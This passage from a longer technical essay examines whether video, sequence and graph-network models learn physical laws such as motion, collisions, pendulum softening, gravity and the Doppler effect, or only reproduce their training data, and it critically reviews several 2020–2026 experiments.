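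Suppose the records of the falling ball also list its colour, the day of the week and who dropped it. Requiring sparsity excludes a rule under which fall times double on Sundays after 2030. If the true times depend on height alone and a sparse rule fits enough drops of red balls, the theorem also applies to blue balls, provided that the rule ignores colour and the heights have the same distribution. It doesn't apply to a much lighter ball of the same size, because weight affects the true fall time in air and so belongs to $A$.

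Height belongs to $A$ too. The event "the drop is higher than 20 metres" has probability one in the new question and had probability zero in training, so $r$ is zero and the required number of examples is infinite. For example, if the model must predict whether the fall takes longer than five seconds, every training label is "no". The answer changes to "yes" at 123 metres under the vacuum law, at 104 metres with drag proportional to speed, and at 90 metres with squared drag. The decision tree predicts "no" at every height. All of these rules fit the data and use exactly one feature, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one over another.

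Physicists sometimes use "sparse" in another sense. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, calls a theory sparse if it has far fewer parameters than the number of experiments it describes. If any group among $N$ components could interact in its own way, a theory would need about $2^N$ parameters, and measuring them all would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform. If each component interacts only with its neighbours, the number of parameters grows in proportion to $N$, and the results of a few experiments are enough to predict the rest. By this count the vacuum law has one parameter, $g$, and each drag law has two, so a handful of accurate drops would be enough to determine their values once the form of the law is known. The quickest way to find the form would be to drop the ball from a height outside the training range. From 100 metres, it would take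 4.5 seconds to fall in a vacuum, 4.9 with drag proportional to speed and 5.4 with drag proportional to speed squared, and a stopwatch could detect these differences.

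## Video models and the motion of simple objects

In the falling-ball case, every learner received height and time as numbers. A video model must work out positions and speeds from pixels before it can apply a law of motion. Such models generate video from opening frames, text or both. Some developers present them as world models, systems that predict how an environment will change. OpenAI, for example, described scaling up models like its own Sora as a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. A general simulator has to be right about speeds and sizes that are absent from its training videos, so success on familiar scenes isn't enough to support that claim.

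In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws. They used a simulated world simple enough that they could choose exactly what to leave out of the training data.

### A flat world with three motions

The simulator showed coloured balls in a flat square 10 units wide. In some videos, a single ball crossed the square at constant speed. In others, two balls met head-on and bounced apart without losing energy. In the rest, a ball with sideways speed fell in a curve. Each video had 32 frames, 0.1 seconds apart. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speeds, and generated the rest.

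The laws are short. A lone ball keeps its speed. In a collision, all balls have the same density, so a ball's mass is proportional to the square of its radius $r$, and the conservation of energy and momentum gives the first ball's new velocity:

$$v_1'=\frac{(r_1^2-r_2^2)\,v_1+2r_2^2\,v_2}{r_1^2+r_2^2}$$

The training videos used radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. The tests outside this range used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6.0, or both. Gravity had the same strength in every video, so no test measured how well a model predicts motion under different gravity.

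The models were diffusion transformers, the design that Sora uses. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until frames appear. These models worked on video compressed by a separate network called an autoencoder. Kang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder unchanged and trained everything else from scratch. The models had 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters, and the training sets had 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. The loss compares compressed frames and contains no term for speed.

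To measure speed, a program located each ball at the average position of its coloured pixels and took the differences between frames. The error of a film was

$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of frames in which they were fully in view, $v_t^i$ is the velocity of ball $i$ in the generated film and $\hat v_t^i$ is its velocity in the simulator. For collisions, only frames after the impact counted. The simulator's own constant-speed films scored 0.010, because reading positions from pixels is slightly inexact, so a model could hardly do better than that.

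### Inside and outside the training range

Larger models and datasets reduced errors on new films within the training range. For motion at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 units per second for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with 3 million films. A constant error of 0.012 over the remaining 2.9 seconds shifts the ball by less than half a pixel. Errors for collisions and falls also shrank.

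Outside the range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, enough to shift a ball by about an eighth of the frame's width. More data did not reliably help. The 89.5-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its dataset grew, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

These averages pool films with unfamiliar sizes, unfamiliar speeds and both, so they don't show how the models treated a fast or a slow ball. A model that replaced each unfamiliar speed with the nearest one from training would be wrong by 0.2 to 1 unit per second for slow balls and by 0.5 to 2 for fast ones. Another experiment suggests that models do something like this. Kang and colleagues trained models on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, leaving out the middle. When the opening frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one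 of the trained ranges. When the gap was narrower, the models reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding back part of the missing range also helped, even when the total number of films stayed the same.

Results were better for collisions. Kang and colleagues cut square holes out of the range of starting velocities for the two balls. Where training data surrounded a hole, the error inside it was about as small as in training, but the error was large for velocities outside the convex hull of the training data. The hull test is informative here because it uses the two velocities, not the pixels. But the constant-speed experiment shows that being inside the hull doesn't guarantee a small error, since a speed of 2.5 also lies between 1 and 4. The two narrow bands in that experiment contain practically two speeds, so a model could fit the training films by sorting balls into slow and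 fast.

The failure on constant speed is surprising in one respect, because the law (the speed afterwards equals the speed before) is a linear function, and Xu and colleagues found that ordinary networks can extrapolate linear functions. But their networks received the relevant quantities as inputs, while a video model must extract speed from pixels and then turn it back into pixels. For collisions, where the law is not linear in the radii, Kang and colleagues supplied the balls' starting state as numbers or text in addition to the frames. This barely changed the errors within the training range. Outside that range, numbers made the errors slightly larger and text made them much larger, perhaps because the extra inputs made it easier to overfit. Providing the right quantities is evidently not enough when the network can still use them in any way that fits the training data.

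### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar objects in PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, giving 70 possible combinations. They reserved ten combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. Even the set of six showed every type of object interacting with every other type, so the test videos differed from the training videos only in which four types appeared together. All objects started at rest, and the models received only the first frame.

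Ten people then watched the generated videos and judged, on first impression, whether the motion obeyed the laws of physics. The table shows the share of videos they found abnormal.

| Parameters | Groups in training | Films in training | Abnormal, familiar groups | Abnormal, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
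| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Scaling made a large difference here, but not for speeds and sizes outside the training range. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the volume of data. The experiment can't separate the two, because both grew tenfold together. Their conclusion is still plausible, since the model trained on six groups already did well on those six, so it didn't obviously need more films of them.

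On the new groups, the share of videos that people judged abnormal fell from 67% to 10%, but a common measure of image similarity, on which identical videos score 1, rose only from 0.943 to 0.951. Human judgement can also miss errors, because a video can look natural and still show the wrong outcome. In one example, a difference of about a pixel decided whether a ball would fit through a gap, and the model generated a believable video of the wrong result.

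In one smaller test, a model was trained on films of a blue square moving past a motionless red ball, and others of the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. It correctly generated films of both objects moving at once. To do this, it only had to treat the two motions as independent, like the effects of two drugs that don't interact. In another test, the training films showed balls bouncing off a wall, but none of the balls was red. When the model generated films of a red ball, the ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

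### When colour, size, speed and shape conflict

Kang and colleagues attribute the failures to models imitating the closest training example. They trained one model on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. When the opening frames showed a slower ball moving right, the first model tended to make it too fast, while the second sometimes made it turn round and move left. Kang and colleagues suggest that the mirrored videos were the closest match. But a slow ball moving right is always closer in velocity to a training ball moving right at 2.5 than to any moving left. The slowest balls moved less than three pixels over the three opening frames, so the second model may have failed to detect their direction.

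The experiments with conflicting attributes are stronger evidence. Each used two attributes with two values each, and training covered two of the four combinations. To compare colour with shape, Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares, all moving at constant speed. When they gave it opening frames with a blue ball, the ball became a blue square immediately after those frames. A red square likewise became a red ball. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed shape.

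Kang and colleagues compared the other pairs of attributes in the same way. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, it made slow blue balls much faster but never changed their colour. From most to least likely to be kept, the attributes were colour, size, velocity and shape. The order was the same when they replaced the autoencoder with one from another video model, CogVideo.

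The model's preference for one attribute over another was sometimes weak. When size and speed varied continuously instead of taking two extreme values, the model mostly preserved both in new combinations, slightly favouring size near the extremes. It also combined colour and size fairly well, but not colour and speed. The errors disappeared in control experiments with only red balls, which supports the view that the conflict caused them.

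In the test of colour against shape, the training videos fit two rules equally well: objects keep their shape, and blue objects are square. Only the first rule is a law of the simulated world, but the loss doesn't favour it. A preference for sparse rules doesn't favour it either, because each rule predicts an object's shape from a single variable, the first from its initial shape and the second from its colour.

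Kang and colleagues attribute the order to the number of pixels each change affects. A new colour alters nearly every pixel of an object, whereas turning a ball into a square alters only those near the corners. A video with the wrong shape therefore stays closer to its opening frames than one with the wrong colour. They tested this explanation with rings, because filling in a ring changes many pixels. As expected, the model no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. The evidence for imitation comes entirely from generated videos, whereas other researchers studying planetary orbits have looked for a law inside the model itself.

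### Pretrained models and real scenes

One objection is that a model trained only on a few moving shapes could not have learned better. Large amounts of real video show balls of every colour at many speeds, which would contradict a rule such as "blue things are square". Kang and colleagues trained from scratch because nobody can say exactly which motions are in the internet video that pretrained models learned from, so a pretrained model that correctly predicts the motion of a fast ball may have seen one in training.

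Kang and colleagues also tested one pretrained model, the openly available Stable Video Diffusion. After further training on constant-speed films, its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for the 89.5-million-parameter model trained from scratch. They conclude that pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem. The evidence for this is weak, because the pretrained model was nearly four times worse even on familiar cases, which they attribute to the large difference between internet video and their bare films. A model that adapts badly to the task can't show much about how pretraining affects extrapolation.

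In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) avoided that mismatch by testing pretrained models on real scenes. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 396 videos of 66 scenarios from solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. In one scenario, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. In others, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. Each video lasts eight seconds. The model receives either up to the first three seconds or only the last frame of that stretch, and must generate the remaining five seconds.

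Three of the four measures compare where things moved. For the simplest, a program marks every pixel that changed at any time in the real film, $M_{\text{real}}$, and in the generated film, $M_{\text{gen}}$, and computes

$$\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

which is 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none. If the dominoes beyond the duck fall in the generated film, they add pixels to the union but not to the overlap, and the value drops. The second measure makes the comparison frame by frame, so timing counts. The third also takes account of how much movement there was at each place, and the fourth is the squared difference between pixel values. Motamed and colleagues filmed every scenario twice under identical conditions and set the combined score so that two real takes reach 100%. A model therefore loses nothing for the randomness of real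 dominoes.

When the benchmark launched in early 2025, the best of eight model versions scored 29.5%, and the models' scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. The versions tested included Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Pika 1.0, and their scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. Motamed and colleagues found that models already solved some scenarios, and they expected rapid progress.

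The benchmark can't establish whether its scenes were outside the support, because the training data of most of these models are not public. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model captures the dynamics of the scene or only because the prompt mentions a fall. Physics-IQ rules out the second explanation, because its text describes the opening of each scene and not the outcome.

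A model can also score low when it has learned the law but gets an object's starting speed wrong. Sora, Runway and Pika received a single frame, and one frame of a rolling ball doesn't show its speed. Motamed and colleagues chose each frame by hand to contain enough information, but a model could still misjudge the speed, and the score would not distinguish this error from a failure to learn the law.

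### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, designed an experiment to separate those two failures. They adapted six pretrained video models, including Wan and Hunyuan, to simulated films of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The 5,206 training films showed lamps of eight shapes and five lengths. They froze the original weights and trained small added modules with a loss that contained no equation of motion. Before this training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

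Gravity, the shaking of the ceiling and a little damping together determine the swing. If the lamp hangs at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, its angular acceleration is

$$\ddot\theta=-\frac{g\sin\theta+\ddot u\cos\theta}{L}-2\zeta\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\,\dot\theta$$

where $u$ is the position of the ceiling, $L$ is the lamp's effective length and $\zeta$ is a small damping constant. For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is nearly equal to $\theta$ and the equation becomes linear. It then predicts resonance, a strong response when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural rhythm. Larger swings bring in the geometry of the rod, which forces the lamp to rise along an arc. They also bring in softening, which makes wide swings take longer than narrow ones:

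$$T=T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the widest angle of the swing in radians and $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing. The period at 60 degrees is 7.1% longer than at 10 degrees, whereas a linear pendulum would have the same period at both angles. Li and colleagues tested each effect separately because a single error score could hide the weaker ones. In the training videos, the rise amounted to 5.8% of the swing's squared displacement, and the correction for softening amounted to only 0.74%.

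All six models reproduced the resonance, and five reproduced the arc. To test softening, Li and colleagues showed the models two seconds of a true swing, with the lamp released from a wide angle and the ceiling at rest. Five models then lengthened the period, by a median of 0.60 to 1.32 times the correct amount. Most of the softening remained when the two seconds came from an artificial linear swing that ended in the same position, so the models were not just continuing the rhythm they had been shown.

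The criterion for success was lenient, since a model passed if its result was closer to the truth than to the linear approximation. The training data also included some wide swings, with about 1% of the windows going beyond 45 degrees, and these windows carried most of the information about softening. The result shows that models can learn a faint regularity from rare examples, but not that they can learn it without any.

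When the models received only a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, Hunyuan left the lamp motionless. When given two seconds of motion ending in that same position, it made the lamp swing at once, with the correct kind of softening. Only Wan reproduced the softening from a single frame, and only in three of four sets of runs. Hunyuan's lamp froze because the model failed to recognise a lamp at rest in an unfamiliar position, not because it hadn't learned gravity. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that a model can produce a wrong video even when it has learned the relevant law.

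Li and colleagues also tested the models on lamps with effective lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. They calculated the lamp length implied by each generated swing. If a model copied its nearest training case, the implied length would be 0.81 or 1.51 metres. For Wan, Hunyuan and a third model, Helios, it was always below 0.81 metres for the shorter lamp and above 1.51 metres for the longer one. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away from the test lengths.

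The best evidence on the objection to the work of Kang and colleagues comes from two comparison models that used Wan's autoencoder but no pretrained video generator. Again, lower error on familiar cases went with worse behaviour on unfamiliar ones. On held-out films of the usual kind, these models' errors were about half of Wan's, and with two seconds of motion they also reproduced the softening. But their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for Wan. When shown a scene with three hanging objects, they merged the objects into one in the centre, where the lamp was in every training film. All six pretrained models kept the objects apart.

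The objection is therefore partly right. Pretraining can supply an inductive bias that training on a small simulated world does not, and the results of Kang and colleagues don't set a limit for models that have it. But the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. The new lengths were at most 17% away from a familiar one, while some of the unfamiliar speeds in the earlier work were 50% above the highest familiar speed. Real video also contains many swinging things, so the models may have learned the regularity in pretraining rather than from the lamp films. Only an experiment in a world like the one that Kang and colleagues built can exclude this possibility.

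The learned motion also departs from the law. The models generate film in two-second windows, each starting from the end of the last. When Li and colleagues kept fewer frames of each window before starting the next, the apparent damping of Wan's lamp rose up to twofold, although a lamp's damping can't depend on how a film is divided. They also trained Wan on a block that rocks and strikes the floor. At each impact, the block lost less than a third as much speed as it should have. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that go along with physical behaviour but don't enforce laws as hard constraints. The lamp results fit that description, but they also show that such a regularity can come close to a law.

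### Right paths, wrong lengths

Generated motion can also go wrong without any change of regime. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who trains a robot to cross a maze. Longer routes use more power, so the engineer chooses example paths whose lengths have a fixed distribution and expects the model to reproduce it. A diffusion model trained on a standard maze task learned to reach the goal, and each path looked reasonable by itself, but the generated paths tended to be longer than the examples.

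Let $\pi(r)$ be the intended distribution of a quantity $r$, such as path length, and $\pi_{\text{model}}(r)$ the distribution measured on the model's output. Nishi and colleagues mainly measure the difference as

$$\frac12\int\left|\pi_{\text{model}}(r)-\pi(r)\right|dr$$

which is the share of probability that would have to move to restore the intended distribution. The training loss doesn't contain this quantity. It compares paths point by point, and small errors in position can add up to a consistent error in length. For example, if the middle of a straight one-metre step shifts sideways by 10 centimetres, the step becomes 2% longer, whether the shift is to the left or to the right. The errors in position cancel on average, but the extra lengths don't.

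Nishi and colleagues used this explanation to predict the distortion. They replaced short pieces of the training paths with similar pieces from other paths, added a little noise and measured the quantity again. These changes imitate the small errors typical of diffusion models. The new measurements closely predicted which values real models produced too often or too rarely in artificial tasks, the maze and a simulated double pendulum. The researchers found the same failure in other types of generative model, including transformers that produce a sequence one step at a time.

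A perfect copy of the joint distribution would have no such distortion. But a small average error doesn't guarantee a small distortion in every quantity someone may later measure. Kang and colleagues report a velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, but this is an average of absolute differences, so we can't tell from it whether the generated balls were consistently a little too fast. For paths, Nishi and colleagues propose changing the coordinates in which the model learns and generates them, and report that this reduces the distortion.

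## Orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Kang and colleagues judged their video models by the motion in the generated films. Planetary orbits allow a closer look, because astronomers have two good ways to predict them, and only one uses a law of force. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the time it takes to go round depends on the size of the ellipse. Anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and timing can say where it will be years ahead. Isaac Newton later derived these patterns from his laws of motion and a single formula for the pull between two bodies:

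$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The formula also applies to a comet that follows a non-elliptical path, passing the Sun once and never returning. A model that accurately predicts the positions of planets could be using either method.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits acquires Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and ignored the planets' weak pull on each other. The positions were either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) on either side of the centre, and treated each bin as a word.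 A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position.

The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead. But the new systems came from the same random generator as the training systems, so this accuracy is joint-distribution generalisation.

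### Teaching the model something new

To find out what these forecasts were based on, Vafa and colleagues examined how the model generalises from a few examples of a new task. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, starts from a proposed description of the world that assigns every input a state. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine how the bodies move next. If the model organises orbits by their state, it should treat orbits in similar states alike when it learns a new task.

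The idea is simplest when there are only a few possible states. The researchers randomly label each state 0 or 1, then fine-tune the model (train it further) on a small number of labelled examples. They repeat this with many random labellings. Two inputs in the same state should always get the same prediction, and two inputs in different states should often get different ones.

For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Every label was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, with different weights for each dataset. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and applied all 100 copies to the same new inputs. For any two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, they then measured how similar the predictions were:

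$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. Finally, they compared these values with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input. The two agreed poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

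A poor result doesn't show that the model has no information about the state, because fine-tuning on 100 examples may lead it to rely on other features instead. For example, the same researchers trained a transformer on records of the board game Othello, and 99.9% of its preferred next moves were legal. It did no better than an untrained network on the probe. But training on game records raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board, from 75% to 96%, so it must have learned something useful about the board.

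An experiment with Othello also suggests why a model might learn only part of the state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Predicting the next move didn't require telling those boards apart. In the solar systems, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so representing that mass would barely improve the transformer's predictions of the path.

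### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also asked for the force directly. They fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems with one planet each. Using symbolic regression, they searched for a formula that would reproduce its predictions from the two masses and the distance. They did this for five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas:

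| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these don't contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a model that received the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar labelled cases. The same search recovered Newton's formula from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the labels and the search method were good enough to recover it.

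They think the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is weak evidence for that. Their description of the procedure indicates that all five samples came from one fine-tuned model. If no short formula fits a model's predictions well, a search may return a different bad formula each time. The formulas show that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but they probably don't describe anything the transformer computed.

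The control also had the advantage of receiving the masses. The transformer saw only positions, which contain very little information about a planet's mass, even though the force is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motions. The search then returned a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong. These checks answer most of the objection. In a small test, three language models from 2025 also mostly failed to predict the forces from positions and ten examples.

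### Fitting an ellipse or computing a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the transformer's design and made three changes to it.

A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so at first two neighbouring bins are no more alike than two distant ones, and training has to put them in order. Liu and colleagues first checked how well training had done this in the model that Vafa and colleagues released. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to match a known quantity as closely as possible. A perfect match has an $R^2$ of 1, but for the planet's coordinates it was only about 0.86. In the best reconstruction, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. A network with such a poor map of positions can't easily work out the distance to the Sun, which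 it needs to calculate the force, although it might store a better map in a form that a linear probe misses.

The bins also obscure the force more directly. The Sun's pull can be detected from three successive positions by comparing the third with where the planet would have been had it continued in a straight line. At weekly intervals, the difference is about 0.0145 AU for the Earth, almost exactly the width of one bin, but only about 1/900 of a bin for Neptune. A model given Neptune's position only to the nearest bin therefore needs a long stretch of the orbit to detect its curve, which favours fitting the shape of the whole orbit.

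Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers, but this let small errors build up. Each predicted position became part of the input for the next, and the errors grew until the planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every size of dataset. Without noise, bins could give better predictions on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found bins better.

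The third change was to shorten the model's view of the past from 100 positions to two. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's mechanics gives approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a(\vec r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\vec a$ is the acceleration that the Sun causes there. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. Two positions are therefore enough for the next prediction, provided that the model can compute the acceleration.

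What the probes found depended on the length of this view. With two positions, they recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and the length, width and orientation of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian model made more accurate predictions, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing the model with the lowest test error would therefore have selected the one that represented the force less well.

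The result from Liu and colleagues is good evidence that a general-purpose transformer can represent a force, and that the failure Vafa and colleagues found depends on design choices, but it doesn't solve the original problem. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, every planet orbited the same Sun, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. Two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls, so a model given only two positions couldn't predict the third.

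The probes also show only that the network contains information about the force. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether its predictions depend on that information. Even a network that computes a force may compute it correctly only at distances covered by its training data. The training orbits ranged from 0.1 to 3.6 units from the Sun. At 10 units, the network might extrapolate the force as badly as an ordinary network extrapolates a ball's fall times.

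An exact match with a known relation may still concern orbits and not forces. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a model trained on simulated positions and velocities recovered Kepler's relation between an orbit's frequency $f$ and half the length of its ellipse, $a$. The relation is $f\propto a^{-3/2}$, and the fitted exponent was −1.4991. But the complete relation for a planet much lighter than its star is

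$$f=\frac{\sqrt{GM}}{2\pi}\,a^{-3/2}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. The fitted line corresponds to $GM=1$, so for a star four times as heavy it would give half the true frequency.

### Networks with part of mechanics built in

Researchers had already extracted force laws from networks by building in more of the structure of mechanics. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used graph networks. One small network computes a message for each pair of bodies, the program adds up the messages that reach each body, and a second small network turns the sum into that body's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages. They trained these networks on simulated groups of four or eight particles that interacted through gravity, electric charge or springs.

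The layout alone didn't make the messages readable as forces. When each message could have 100 components, the strongest ones bore almost no relation to the true force, with an $R^2$ of 0.004 for an inverse-square force in two dimensions. When the researchers allowed only two components, or penalised unnecessary ones, it rose to about 0.99. Symbolic regression could then turn a message into a formula. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, it gave

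$$\frac{(0.021\,\Delta x-0.077\,\Delta y)\,m_2}{r^3}$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are differences in position and $m_2$ is the mass of the body that pulls. This is the inverse-square pull measured along one slanted direction. The extraction didn't succeed for every force and every way of training.

Cranmer and colleagues also report that a formula generalised better than the network it came from. That result concerns dark matter, not orbits. Simulations of the universe contain clumps of dark matter called halos, and the task was to predict the excess density $\delta$ around each halo from the halo's properties and those of its neighbours. The researchers withheld every halo with $\delta$ above 1, where the density is more than twice the average. These made up 20% of the data. From a network trained on the rest, they extracted the formula

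$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $M_i$ is the mass of halo $i$, $r_{ij}$ is its distance from halo $j$, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. On the training data, the network had an average error of 0.063 and the formula 0.081. On the withheld halos, the network's error more than doubled to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

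The formula predicted outcomes larger than any in its training data, although it isn't an established law. It has seven fitted constants, and nobody derived it from the physics of dark matter. The comparison covers one dataset and one way of splitting it, so it doesn't show that extracted formulas usually generalise better.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the approach to the real solar system. They took the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, from a NASA database at half-hour intervals. The database is itself the product of gravitational calculations fitted to observations, so it is cleaner than a record of telescope sightings. They trained the network on thirty years of data and validated it on the next three. They didn't give the network the masses. Instead, they gave each body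 a number that training adjusted along with the rest of the network.

The researchers built in Newton's second law by dividing the total force on each body by that body's adjustable number, and his third law by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not favor any direction in space. The network still had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance between them.

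The trained network's accelerations were off by about 0.2%, but the orbits computed from them began to drift after several months. Symbolic regression then tested more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses again, their average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The predicted orbits were then as accurate as those computed from Newton's law with the true masses. The masses of bodies that hardly affect any others remained uncertain, for the same reason that Vafa and colleagues' transformer could learn little about planets' masses.

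Lemos and colleagues write that their formula should work at any scale, even for galaxies, while the network is accurate only for inputs like its training data. That is reasonable, but their validation data covered the same bodies over three more years. Astronomers trust the formula at larger scales because of other observations. Lemos and colleagues also stress that nobody can discover a theory without prior assumptions. Their own assumptions reduced the problem to finding one function of two masses and a distance, a much smaller task than the one Vafa and colleagues set their transformer.

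### Changing the speed in a radar model

A network may contain a physical quantity without using it. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, addressed this problem for a simpler law, the Doppler effect. A radar wave that bounces off a moving object returns with its frequency shifted by

$$f=\frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $v$ is the radial velocity, the speed at which the object approaches or recedes from the radar. Their transformer has 3.2 million parameters. It receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the spectrum that a radar would record, meaning how much power returns at each frequency shift. Neither the velocity nor the law's frequency appears in its training data. It learned from people walking in fixed directions, and Chen and colleagues tested it on random walks.

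They multiplied the radial part of every marker's motion by a factor $\alpha$, leaving the sideways part unchanged, and measured the average frequency of the predicted spectrum. The law requires this frequency to change by the same factor. With $m_f(\alpha)$ for the model's response and $m_g(\alpha)$ for the response that the law requires, the score was

$$M=1-\frac{\sum_\alpha\big(m_f(\alpha)-m_g(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha\big(m_g(\alpha)-\bar m_g\big)^2}$$

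where $\bar m_g$ is the average of $m_g$ over all factors. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the model scored 0.988 for factors between −1.16 and 1.16. (A negative factor reverses the motion.) When the researchers removed the radial motion and changed only the sideways motion, which causes almost no Doppler shift, the predictions hardly changed.

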